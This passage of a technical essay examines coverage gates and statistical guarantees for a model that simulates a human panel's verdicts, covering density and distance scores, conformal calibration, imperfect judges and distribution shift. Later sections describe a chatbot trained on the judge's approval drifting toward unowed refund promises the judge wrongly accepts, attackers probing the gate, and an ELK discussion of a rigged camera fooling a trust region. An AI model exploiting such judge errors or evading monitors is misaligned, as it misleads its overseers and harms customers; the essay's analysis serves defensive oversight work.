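Software testers have also taken the attributes from the network itself. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a test set pushes above a chosen activation level, and a finer version divides each neuron's range into regions. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) object that users must set conditions such as the number of regions, and that these conditions may not reflect how the system behaves. Their method finds the neurons with the most influence on the output, automatically groups each one's activity into clusters, and measures the share of cluster combinations that the tests reach. This removes one choice, but the user still decides how many neurons to include. Ten neurons with two clusters each would again give 1,024 combinations.

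### Measuring distance

A distance score has no cells, but it depends on how much weight each feature receives. Suppose a gate represents a refund question by the price of the order in pounds and the number of days since purchase. A new question concerns a £100 order from 10 days ago. The tested set contains two similar questions:

| Tested question | Did the model match the panel? | Distance with price in pounds | Distance with price in hundreds of pounds |
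|---|---|---|---|
| £130 order, 10 days ago | Yes | 30 | 0.3 |
| £100 order, 30 days ago | No | 20 | 20 |

Measuring prices in hundreds of pounds instead of pounds changes the nearest tested question from one the model got wrong to one it got right. The company can't determine from the tested inputs alone how many pounds should count as much as one day. It could follow the common practice of dividing each feature by its spread, but that assumes a typical difference in price matters to the panel as much as a typical difference in time. An embedding builds in hundreds of such assumptions, which come from training for some other purpose.

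More elaborate distances have the same difficulty. One example comes from an online discussion of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report facts that it has learned but that its output doesn't show. A commenter suggested comparing states in the system's model of the world with states in a model of human understanding. The value of a machine state would be an average over nearby human states, and a machine state far from all of them would get a warning or a penalty for lying outside a "trust region".

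The commenter's first distance measured how far an adversary could drive the two models' predictions apart by choosing actions to feed to both. This was too strict, because two states that agreed on almost everything would count as maximally distant if some sequence of actions eventually led to a confident disagreement. The commenter then proposed giving less weight to later disagreements. A critic replied with a case in which someone has rigged the camera to show exactly what the human model predicts. The rigged state would have zero distance from the genuine state it imitates, so the trust region would include it. The commenter agreed, but argued that the system would have to pass through detectably bad states to reach the rigged state. The critic doubted this, and they did not resolve the question.

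### Why low density is not a fixed property

Density depends on how the designer chooses to represent the inputs, even though it appears to be determined by the data alone and therefore more objective than distance. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show this in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. They assume that the designer knows the true density exactly, so their argument does not depend on estimation errors.

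Suppose the designer replaces a continuous variable x with z = h(x), where h is a smooth increasing function. The new density is

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / h′(x)

The density falls where h spreads points apart and rises where h brings them together. Now let h be the cumulative distribution function F, which gives the share of inputs at or below x. The slope of F is the density itself, F′(x) = p_X(x), so

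p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / p_X(x) = 1

For example, let x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 0.1 at x = 0.05 and 1.9 at x = 0.95, so a density gate would refuse the first point before the second. Setting z = F(x) = x² maps the two points to 0.0025 and 0.9025, and z has density 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. Taking the square root of z recovers x, so no information is lost, but a density gate that uses z must accept every input or refuse every input.

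The designer can do the same with many variables by applying to each one its cumulative distribution given the variables before it, which makes the density 1 everywhere. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that for almost any positive score s(x), some reversible map makes the density of each input equal its score. The map needs to change only one coordinate.

Requiring the vectors to follow a standard distribution, as a variational autoencoder does, isn't enough to avoid this either. Le Lan and Dinh show that in two or more dimensions, a reversible map can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

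Infinitely many regions contain 95% of the probability, so the threshold alone does not determine which inputs are covered. On a standard bell curve, a gate could refuse 5% of ordinary inputs by refusing values more than 1.96 from the centre, values above 1.645, or values within 0.063 of the centre. The company's 95th-percentile rule likewise sets the share of ordinary questions that go to the panel, and the score determines which ones.

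Le Lan and Dinh accept that engineers rarely set out to choose representations that defeat their own detectors, but they point out that data pass through many transformations that nobody chose with detection in mind, such as a camera's colour settings. In one constructed example, an image is almost entirely shades of black, with a few white pixels that stand out at once. The white pixels occupy such a narrow range of colour values that their density equals that of the black ones, so a density rule accepts them and flags a particular dark grey instead.

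This proof does not apply directly to text, which is discrete, but text requires similar choices. The probability of a sentence depends on how the designer splits it into tokens and whether the designer counts two phrasings as the same input. Reversible maps do not change the probability of a whole cell, but the designer still has to choose the cells.

These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every representation, but density may still be useful in a suitable one. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) used a density estimate to separate reliable from unreliable predictions on four sets of materials data, including the strength of steel alloys and the temperatures at which materials become superconducting. With several types of model, low density helped identify where predictions became much worse. A company could run the same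 check on its own tested set before relying on a density score.

Le Lan and Dinh also discuss density ratios, which compare the density of ordinary inputs with a stated density for unusual ones. A reversible map divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. To use the ratio, the designer must say what unusual inputs look like, which seemed unnecessary with a density score alone.

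Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use two bell curves to show why this matters. Ordinary inputs centre on 0 and unusual ones on 2, both with standard deviation 1, so

density of unusual inputs / density of ordinary inputs = e^(2x − 2)

A density gate flags x = −3 before x = 2, because the ordinary density is only 0.004 at −3, compared with 0.054 at 2. This is the wrong point to flag first, since ordinary inputs are about 3,000 times as dense as unusual ones at −3, while unusual inputs are about seven times as dense as ordinary ones at 2.

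### How much the choices matter in practice

Offline reinforcement learning provides a good test, because several methods train the same kind of ensemble but turn its outputs into a score differently. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2022) compared six such scores with the real prediction error on two simulated running tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper. It tested the scores first on logs from controllers whose data the model hadn't seen, then on behaviour from controllers that had learned to exploit the model's mistakes. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the score orders inputs exactly as the error does and 0 means no relation.

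| Score | HalfCheetah, unseen logs | HalfCheetah, exploiting | Hopper, unseen logs | Hopper, exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest noise predicted by any network | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement between two networks | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
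| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Four of the scores do about equally well, including the one MOReL uses, which is the largest disagreement between two networks. The other two are nearly useless on HalfCheetah, even though they come from the same networks and researchers had proposed both as measures of uncertainty.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the scores tracked prediction error or distance from the logged data. They used AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen problem case above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. The ensemble standard deviation scored 0.90 at finding the largest tenth of prediction errors and 0.79 at finding the tenth of steps farthest from the data. The model was sometimes accurate far from its data, and the scores could stay low there. This is good for a gate meant to catch errors, but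 a designer who judged the gate by how often it flagged distant inputs would underrate it.

The other settings also mattered. Lu and colleagues ran an automatic search over the type of score, its weight, the number of networks and the length of the imagined rollouts. Across 12 tasks, the best weight ranged from 0.21 to 39.08, the best rollout length from 5 to 47 steps and the best number of networks from 6 to 13. The tuned method averaged 65.2 on a standard scale, compared with 34.2 for the researchers' rerun of MOPO, an earlier method. On one Hopper task, the result rose from 24.9 to 105.8. The search changed all four settings together, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the score alone.

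Small changes to a score's formula also had large effects. The variance worked well as a penalty on HalfCheetah but never on Hopper, where the standard deviation, its square root, sometimes worked well. Taking the square root barely changes which inputs look most uncertain, so a gate with a fixed threshold would treat the two scores almost alike, but a method that subtracts the score from the agent's reward is much more sensitive to the difference. Scores that take a maximum, like MOReL's, also tend to rise as the ensemble grows, so a threshold set for four networks may not suit ten.

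Li and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion about image classifiers. They argue that a distance score measures how far an input's features are from those in training, and an uncertainty score measures how unsure the model is about which known label to assign, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution from the training data. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped almost completely. A distance score separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

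Li and colleagues also set thresholds much as the company does, so that 95% of familiar images passed. Across 14 large image models, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed on average, based on their uncertainty scores. On a language task, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, more than 95% of the examples from one outside dataset passed, and more than 92% from another. Accepting some examples from the first dataset may have been harmless, because it poses the same kind of problem as the training data and the model may have answered correctly. The dogs had no correct label available, so accepting any of them was an error.

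The two sets of results are compatible. Lu and colleagues changed the controller within one environment, while Li and colleagues mostly introduced new categories. Uncertainty can track error fairly well under the smaller change and fail to do so under the larger one. More ordinary data may not help with new categories because, as Li and colleagues note, an ensemble becomes more certain as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They also found that deliberately degrading a density model of image features steadily improved its detection of unfamiliar images.

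### Making the choices explicit

Designers who must make these choices anyway can write them down where others can criticise them. In a 2026 post on its chief technology officer's blog, Foretellix, an autonomous-vehicle testing company, recommends an explicit coverage map for training and evaluating AI systems. The designer lists the dimensions that seem important and the values each can take. For an AI system running a business, these might include the type of temptation (profit, reputation or self-preservation) and the agent's role. The designer then crosses two dimensions at a time to form buckets and varies everything else at random. For each bucket, the designer records how often the tests have exercised it and how often the system failed there.

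Both numbers matter because, in the post's illustrative map, failure rates alone would make the least-tested bucket look safest. That bucket, for an AI chief executive tempted by profit, has the lowest failure rate, 0.5%, but has had only 23% of its planned tests. The bucket for an AI researcher tempted by reputation has a failure rate of 5.2% and has had 95% of its planned tests.

Designers revise the map as they learn. They can split a bucket, give it more weight, or add a dimension after an unexpected failure. Anyone can copy the map, try a new dimension, and drop that dimension if it reveals nothing. After deployment, the developers can record which buckets real cases fall into and compare them with the ones they planned for. The map could also serve as a gate that accepts an input only if its bucket has had enough tests and few enough failures.

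A map makes the attributes, the combinations and the expected number of tests public, so a critic can see, for example, that nobody has tested returns of opened goods. It doesn't show that the attributes are the right ones. The post calls it a "spec bug" when the map omits a whole area, such as price collusion with a competitor, and says that such gaps can't be listed in advance, even though they are obvious once found. An AI system that could run any kind of business has no fixed set of dimensions, which the post considers perhaps the hardest problem. Someone must also decide how many tests are enough and which bucket each new input belongs to, and sorting inputs at scale would probably need another learned classifier.

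Foretellix describes its case as "a methodology import argument, not a result". The method has a track record in vehicle and electronics testing, but the post reports no experiment on AI alignment. The post also warns that coverage helps less with security than with accidents, because an adversary can pick the worst case.

An admissibility standard goes further by specifying what evidence a simulator needs before anyone relies on its verdicts. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, propose one for world models that test robots or self-driving cars by generating video of what would happen next. Their ladder has five levels:

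- L0: the video looks realistic.
- L1: the simulated world responds to the actions of the system under test.
- L2: the developer declares the conditions and the length of time for which the simulation is valid, and the simulator detects and refuses inputs outside those conditions.
- L3: engineers can tell whether a failure came from the simulator or from the system under test.
- L4: results in simulation predict results in the real world within the declared conditions.

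L2 effectively requires a coverage gate, but Oefinger and colleagues define the simulator's boundary by the distribution of conditions in its training data, so an input could lie inside it and still produce a wrong simulation. The ladder doesn't require measured agreement between simulated and real results until L4. L2 calls for checks against real behaviour within the declared conditions, but the ladder doesn't specify how many checks are enough or how an engineer should draw the boundary.

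They tried the lower levels on two driving models, Vista and Epona, with 400 short clips. Vista did better on the standard measure of video realism, but Epona followed the commanded manoeuvre in 54% of cases, compared with 33% for Vista and 12.5% by chance. Realism was therefore a poor guide to whether the simulated car followed commands.

They then measured how long each simulation remained valid, meaning that its average position error stayed within 1.8 metres. Vista lasted 1.6 seconds and Epona 3.2. The tolerance is half the width of a typical American traffic lane, which is reasonable, but others are possible. If error grew steadily, halving the tolerance would roughly halve both times. Because the tolerance is published, a user with a narrower road can work out a different limit.

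The trial measured only the time limit, so it did not include a complete L2 gate. Oefinger and colleagues say that there are not yet methods for defining the boundary and reliably detecting departures from it across different kinds of robot. Their standard specifies what a developer must declare, but leaves the hardest part of the declaration to later research.

### Tuning on held-out failures

The company could make these choices by testing instead of settling them in theory. It can hold back some of the model's known failures, try many combinations of embedding, distance and threshold, and keep the one that catches the most failures for a given number of refusals. Lu and colleagues' results show how much such tuning can gain. This is sound practice when future failures resemble the ones held back.

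A gate tuned on held-out failures can miss almost all new failures if they differ from the held-out ones, as an extension of Li and colleagues' example of the two bell curves shows. Suppose all the held-out failures come from the curve centred on 2. The best gate that refuses 5% of ordinary inputs then refuses everything above 1.645 and catches 64% of such failures. If new failures come from a curve centred on −2, this tuned gate catches about one in 7,500 of them. An untuned gate that refuses anything more than 1.96 from the centre of the ordinary inputs also refuses 5% of those inputs, but it catches 52% of both kinds of failure.

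Li and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. When they kept only the 32 feature directions best suited to detecting one set of unfamiliar images, detection improved for that set but worsened for two others. They also trained a classifier on keyboards, porcupines and a third category, "unfamiliar", whose examples were cups and skyscrapers. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did badly on hamsters and mice, which were more like the familiar categories. They conclude that an extra category works only if its examples represent the unfamiliar inputs the classifier will actually receive.

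Training a classifier on unfamiliar examples can also make it worse. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a large set of outside images, it got better at detecting most kinds of new object, but not handwritten digits. Its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%. A separate gate would leave the simulator's accuracy unchanged, but it could make a similar mistake by rejecting altered inputs that the simulator handles well.

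The company can check for this by holding out whole topics instead of random questions. For example, it might tune the gate on failures about deliveries and refunds, then count how many failures about warranties the gate catches. If the gate catches far fewer of these than of the delivery and refund failures, the tuned settings probably depend on the topics used to choose them. Repeating the test, holding out each topic in turn, would show how much the result varies, but only among topics the panel has already judged.

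## What a gate guarantees when inputs come from a known distribution

Holding out topics gives the company a rough idea of how well its gate works when questions change, but not an error rate it can promise. The company can promise an error rate if future questions come from the same distribution as its test questions, called the reference distribution, μ. This might be the distribution of questions customers send in an ordinary month. The company doesn't need a formula for μ, only a way to draw questions from it at random.

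The statistical guarantee has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the test questions,

Pr(the gate accepts x and f(x) ≠ f*(x)) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

As before, f is the simulator and f* is the target. ε limits how often false acceptances occur, and δ is the chance that an unusually easy set of test questions has misled the company. The guarantee holds however the gate calculates its score. A gate with a poor score can have the same guarantee as one with a good score, but it will usually have to refuse more questions.

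### Two error rates

The guarantee limits the probability that a question is both accepted and wrongly judged. Dividing this probability by the acceptance rate gives the error rate among accepted questions. In the invented example from the start, 43 of 1,000 questions were falsely accepted, a probability of 4.3%. Since 850 questions were accepted in total, the error rate among them was 5.1%.

The chance that a gate accepts a question and the model gets it wrong can be much lower than the error rate among accepted questions. If a gate accepts ten questions in 1,000 and five of those verdicts are wrong, the joint chance is only 0.5%, but the error rate among accepted questions is 50%. Someone who has just received a verdict from the model would want to know the error rate among accepted questions. The joint chance is more useful for estimating how many errors a month's questions will produce.

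*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) calls the chance that an input is both accepted and wrong "generalized risk", and the error rate among accepted inputs "selective risk". It recommends generalized risk for comparing systems across many thresholds, because averaging selective risk gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Switching measures substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of the paper's six datasets. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) also uses generalized risk, calling it "accepted-error mass".

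A stricter threshold usually lowers both rates but leads to more refusals. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Their network misclassified about 6.5% of the images when it labeled all of them. They used about 5,000 images to set each threshold, with δ = 0.001, and another 5,000 to test it. The last column is their measured error multiplied by the acceptance rate.

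| Promised error among accepted | Measured error among accepted | Acceptance rate | Joint chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% | 0.72% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% | 1.26% |
| 3% | 2.61% | 89.7% | 2.34% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% | 4.66% |

Lowering the setting from 5% to 1% increased the share of images refused from 4% to about 21%. At 1%, roughly three-quarters of the refusals were needless because the network would have labelled those images correctly.

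### How many tests a promise needs

Suppose the company fixes its model, gate and threshold, then draws n fresh questions from μ and finds no false acceptances. If the true joint chance were ε, a clean result would have probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The company can rule out any ε for which this is below δ, so the smallest n that supports the promise satisfies

(1 − ε)ⁿ = δ, or n = ln δ / ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/δ) / ε

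For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so guaranteeing ε = 0.1% requires about 3,000 questions with no false acceptances. This is the zero-error case of the exact binomial bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use.

Refused questions count towards the 3,000 because they can't be false acceptances. If the gate accepts 85% of questions, the company needs the panel's verdict on only about 2,550 of them. Those verdicts support a slightly weaker guarantee for accepted questions alone, an error rate of at most about 0.12%.

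The questions must be fresh because training and tuning adapt the system to the data they use. A gate that stores and refuses every known failure will have no false acceptances on those questions, however many it has on others. The questions must also be drawn at random. Testing on the 3,000 most common questions, or on 3,000 that the staff found interesting, would not support the guarantee.

One false acceptance raises the required number of questions to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. A gate that meets the promised limit can also fail the test. If the true joint chance is 0.05%, half the limit, the probability of 3,000 questions without a false acceptance is only 22%. To pass nine times in ten, the gate needs a true joint chance of about one in 28,000.

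The company's gate, an invented example, falls far short of this standard. If its 1,000 questions were a random draw from μ, 43 false acceptances would give a 95% upper bound of 5.5% on the joint chance of acceptance and error, and 6.5% on the error rate among accepted questions. To promise 0.1%, the company would need a much better simulator or a gate that refused far more questions.

### Choosing the threshold without spoiling the test

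The calculation so far assumes that the company chose its threshold before testing it. If the company tries 100 thresholds on the same questions and keeps the most permissive one that passes, that one may have passed by luck.

One remedy is to divide δ among the attempts. Geifman and El-Yaniv search by repeatedly halving the range of thresholds, so 5,000 examples need only 13 attempts, and each attempt gets δ/13. Each attempt gets a smaller share when a method tries every combination of thresholds. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, gate a language model that marks factual answers as right or wrong. If the model's confidence doesn't meet a first threshold, it searches the web and tries again, and the new verdict is accepted only if it meets a second threshold. Their proof covers any fixed pair of thresholds, but their main procedure searches over many pairs,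 so they also report a more conservative version that divides δ by the number of pairs.

Another remedy is to test thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. This avoids dividing δ among the thresholds. The procedure can choose a threshold whose true error exceeds the target only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

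### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction, which the robot's safety filter used to limit false alarms on familiar runs, can also limit false acceptances. The company needs calibration questions on which it knows whether the model matched the panel. Suppose it has n of these and chooses the loosest threshold at which the number of false acceptances, k, satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the next question, which might be a false acceptance. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) explains the corresponding term in its method as a limit on how much one unseen input can add to the risk. With ε = 0.1% and no false acceptances, the rule needs 999 questions, about a third as many as before.

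This promise is weaker because it holds only on average over repeated calibrations. A gate whose true joint chance is 0.2% has a 14% chance of getting through 999 questions without an error. The company would then use a gate with twice the promised error rate. Stricter gates from other calibrations would bring the average down, but the company calibrates only once.

The rule depends on two assumptions. First, the calibration questions and the next question must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from μ are exchangeable. If the gate is calibrated on December's questions and used in January, the questions may not be, since January brings more returns. Second, the loss must change in only one direction as the threshold loosens. False acceptances meet this condition because accepting more questions can't remove an error already accepted.

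The error rate among accepted questions can rise or fall as the threshold changes, so it needs a different rule. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) keep a running total for language models that choose the better of two answers. Each correct accepted verdict subtracts the target error rate α from the total, and each wrong one adds 1 − α. The threshold passes if the total is −1 or lower, which leaves room for one more error.

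The company can apply this rule at a single threshold. With α = 5% and 850 accepted questions, 43 errors give a total of +0.5, which fails, while 41 give −1.5, which passes. The exact binomial bound at 95% confidence would allow only 31 errors, ten fewer, because its guarantee covers this particular calibration instead of an average over many.

To measure confidence, *SCOPE* shows the model each pair of answers in both orders and averages its preferences, so a model that favours whichever answer comes first appears uncertain. With a target error rate of 10%, the error rate among accepted verdicts averaged 9.7% to 9.9% on three benchmarks with four models, over 1,000 random data splits. The acceptance rate ranged from 25% to 98%, depending on the model and benchmark. A threshold chosen only to meet the target on the calibration data gave error rates of up to 12.4%.

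### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate*, by Jung and colleagues, offers the stronger kind of guarantee for the gate on simulated human preferences described earlier. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, people will agree with at least a fraction 1 − α of the verdicts the system gives.

The confidence score comes from simulated annotators. The researchers show a language model five examples of one person's preferences, ask it to judge a new pair of texts, and repeat this for five people. They average the five sets of probabilities and use the highest average as the confidence, which is low when the simulated people disagree.

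For GPT-4 on summaries, this cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual agreement from 0.196 to 0.039. The gap still fell to 0.079 when random preferences replaced the people's, so most of the improvement seems to come from averaging over varied prompts, and a smaller part from imitating particular people.

Jung and colleagues then set the threshold using the exact binomial bound and a fixed order of tests. They start with only the most confident verdicts and loosen the threshold until the upper bound on disagreement exceeds α. Each of the system's three models gets a third of δ and its own threshold. With δ = 0.1 and a target of 90% agreement, a model needs at least 33 accepted calibration verdicts for any threshold to qualify, even if people agree with all of them.

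The results below are averages over random splits of the data. The chatbot comparisons came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers.

| Task | Promised agreement | Average measured agreement | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 80% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| Summaries | 90% | 90.9% | 55.7% |
| Summaries | 95% | 95.6% | 28.9% |
| Chatbot answers | 80% | 81.7% | 79.1% |
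| Chatbot answers | 85% | 86.2% | 63.2% |
| Chatbot answers | 90% | 90.8% | 48.1% |

With δ = 0.1, the guarantee should hold in at least 90% of splits. It did for summaries at the 90% target, as noted earlier, and for chatbot answers at the 85% target, where it held in 91.0% of splits. The misses were small, and the worst split for summaries at the 90% target reached 88.6%. When the researchers instead chose the loosest threshold at which GPT-4 met that target on the calibration data, they accepted slightly more comparisons (57.7%) but met the target in only 47.5% of splits. The binomial bound therefore made the guarantee much more reliable and only slightly reduced the share of comparisons accepted.

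These guarantees concern the error rate among accepted comparisons. For summaries at the 90% target, the system gave a verdict on little more than half of the comparisons, and people disagreed with 9.1% of those verdicts. The system therefore gave a verdict that people disagreed with on about 5% of all comparisons.

The system also tended to refuse comparisons that people found hard. On a sample of chatbot answers, an average of 82% of annotators agreed with the majority on refused comparisons, compared with 90% on accepted ones. Some of the simulator's failures to predict judgments therefore came from disagreement among people.

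Both this system and *SCOPE* choose between two texts. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends such guarantees to choices among more than two candidates. The company's verdicts are yes or no, so they already fit the simpler case of two options.

### Testing with an imperfect judge

Three thousand panel verdicts are expensive, so the company might ask another language model to judge most of the test questions, but that judge makes mistakes too. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to account for these mistakes when certifying that a language model's failure rate is below a limit α. The method uses a small set of human labels to measure the judge's error rate and a much larger set of the judge's labels to measure the model's failure rate.

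The human labels give two rates. TPR is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. If the model's true failure rate were exactly α, the judge would flag a share

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α

Suppose α is 25%, TPR 90% and FPR 10%, so α′ is 30%. If the judge labelled 10,000 answers and the company knew the TPR and FPR exactly, the company could certify the model at 95% confidence when the judge flagged fewer than about 29.2% of the answers. That corresponds to an estimated true failure rate of 24.1%.

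But the company has to estimate TPR and FPR. With 100 human labels, 25 of them failures, the method of Feng and colleagues lowers the cut-off to about 25.0%, equivalent to an estimated failure rate of 18.8%. About 98% of the uncertainty now comes from the human labels, so more labels from the judge would barely help. A test on the 100 human labels alone would require 17 failures or fewer, so the judge's 10,000 labels add little in this example.

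Feng and colleagues call the loss from estimating the judge's accuracy the "Oracle Gap" and found it in every practical method they compared. Their method beats direct human testing only when the judge is good enough, and they derive the conditions for this. Some alternatives that treat the judge as a black box detected safe models more often. Feng and colleagues accept this because their method also shows how good the judge is, which helps developers choose one.

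For a coverage gate, a "failure" would be a false acceptance. Correcting for a judge's bias works only if the judge is as accurate on the large set as on the human-labelled one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that these corrections can fail when the two sets come from different distributions. Methods that assume a fixed chance that a flagged answer is bad are especially sensitive, because that chance changes with the proportion of bad answers. The judge's true and false positive rates can stay the same when that proportion changes, but not if the new answers are harder to judge.

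### When the inputs change

Let ν be the new distribution of questions, and suppose that no question is more than W times as likely under ν as under μ. Let F be the set of all false acceptances. Then

ν(F) = Σ ν(x) ≤ W · Σ μ(x) = W · μ(F) ≤ Wε

where both sums run over the questions x in F. The chance of a false acceptance can therefore grow by a factor of W at most, provided that the model, the gate and the panel's standards stay the same.

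| W | Largest joint chance if ε = 0.1% | Clean tests from μ needed to promise 0.1% under ν |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 10 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 100%, which is no bound | 3,000,000 |

Suppose 2% of questions concern earphones, and an advertisement raises this to 20%. If the mix of questions within each topic stays the same, W is 10. If every false acceptance concerns earphones, the original 0.1% rate means the gate wrongly accepts 5% of earphone questions. The new rate is then 5% of 20%, or 1%, which equals the bound. If the false acceptances are spread evenly across topics, the rate stays at 0.1%. The company can't tell from 3,000 clean tests which case it is in.

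The W-fold bound applies to the joint chance that the gate accepts a question and the verdict is wrong. The error rate among accepted questions can grow by more than a factor of W, because the gate may also accept fewer questions under ν. If the joint chance rises to 1% while the acceptance rate falls to 10%, one accepted verdict in ten is wrong.

No finite W covers a question that had zero probability under μ, such as one about a product launched since the tests. The company could make a separate promise for each topic. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a paper on language models that make decisions, calls methods for doing this group-conditional. The promises would then still hold if the popularity of topics changed, as long as the questions within each topic stayed similar. Promising 0.1% for each of 20 topics would need about 60,000 clean tests, and more if the company wanted 95% confidence in all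 20 promises at once.

If the company can measure how the mix has changed, it can instead give more weight to the kinds of calibration questions that have become more common. *CS-WCP* (2026) does this for language-model judges whose traffic falls into a fixed set of groups, and allows for uncertainty about the size of each group. Its guarantee is the usual 1 − α minus terms for that uncertainty and for changes other than a new mix of groups, so it is weak when those terms are large.

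Experiments on changed inputs have had mixed results. Jung and colleagues calibrated their system on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from others. At the 90% target, the guarantee still held in 90.7% of splits, but the acceptance rate was 31.8%, compared with 48.1% in the main experiment. The change was fairly mild because the questions and voters still came from the same site.

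*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested a method that removes doubtful claims from a language model's answers. When the calibration claims came from a different distribution, factuality could fall below the promised level, especially when that level was high. Some ways of scoring claims held up better, but the method could then keep much less of the answers. *SHIFT-JEV* cites a similar finding, that such guarantees fail after a shift unless someone verifies them again. To do that, the company would need a fresh random sample of the new questions and more panel verdicts.

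A new sample helps only if the questions don't change afterward. A system that trains against the simulator keeps changing its outputs in response to the simulator's results, so W may be unknown and growing. Other methods give guarantees for arbitrary test inputs but depend on different assumptions.

Even if μ doesn't change, the guarantee limits only the average frequency of false acceptances and gives no information about whether a particular question is one. If customers send 100,000 questions a month, a joint chance of 0.1% allows an average of 100 false acceptances a month. Suppose one falsely accepted question has a one-in-a-million probability under μ. The 3,000 tests have only a 0.3% chance of including it, and it adds almost nothing to customers' error rate. But if someone finds that question and sends it every time, W becomes a million and the model is wrong every time.

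## Inputs chosen by a system that optimises against the simulator

If the classifier wrongly accepts a question that has a one-in-a-million chance of being asked, the mistake does little harm unless something selects for that question. The danger therefore depends on what chooses the inputs and how strongly it favours those the simulator gets wrong.

| What chooses the inputs | Example | Relation to the simulator's errors |
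|---|---|---|
| Nature | Customers in an ordinary month | None |
| Slow drift | Customers after a product launch | None, though the new questions may be harder |
| A system trained for reward inside the simulator | The chatbot, trained to win the model's approval | Training favours errors that raise the reward |
| An informed attacker | A fraudster who probes the gate | The attacker searches for errors on purpose |
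| The simulator's maker | An engineer who controls its training data | The maker can plant errors and knows where they are |

A statistical guarantee covers inputs that arise naturally, and the W-fold bound extends it to drift of a known size. Inputs chosen by a system trained for reward are harder to guard against, even if the system has no hostile intent and no information about the gate.

### How training finds the errors

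Suppose the company trains its chatbot on the model's verdicts. Customers still choose the questions, but the chatbot writes the answers, so it now determines part of every input the model judges.

At first, 99% of the chatbot's answers are ordinary, and the model and the panel both approve 90% of them. The other 1% promise a refund the company doesn't owe. The panel would approve only 20% of these promises, but the model approves 99%, because the tested set contained similar promises to business customers. In each round, the chatbot answers many questions and the company trains it to imitate the answers the model approved. The ratio of refund promises to ordinary answers grows by a factor of 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 per round.

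| Round | Share of answers promising a refund | Model's approval | Panel's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90.1% | 89.3% |
| 24 | 9% | 90.8% | 83.7% |
| 48 | 49% | 94.5% | 55.4% |
| 100 | 99% | 98.9% | 20.5% |

The company sees only the model's approval, which rises throughout training. Errors in the other direction, where the model rejects a good answer, become rarer because training moves the chatbot away from those answers. The two kinds of error therefore don't cancel out in training, even if they do in a test average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that a slightly wrong world model can become dangerously wrong once an agent optimises against it.

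Suppose the company adds a gate that accepts every ordinary answer but refuses 95% of the possible wordings of a refund promise, and that a refusal counts as disapproval. The other 5% of wordings resemble tested answers closely enough to pass every time. They start as 0.05% of all answers, and their ratio to ordinary answers still grows by a factor of 1.1 per round. Refund promises therefore make up half of all answers after about 80 rounds instead of 48. A gate that would catch 95% of these errors in a test before training delays this outcome by about 30 rounds.

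The gap matters because the same wordings consistently pass the gate. The chatbot would stop promising refunds if the gate detected the promise itself and refused every version. It would also stop if the gate refused a random 95% of promises regardless of wording, because a promise would then score lower on average than an ordinary answer. Sending refused answers to the panel gives the company correct verdicts on those answers, but the panel never sees the wordings that pass. The company would also have to send the panel a random sample of accepted answers, and keep drawing new samples as the chatbot changed.

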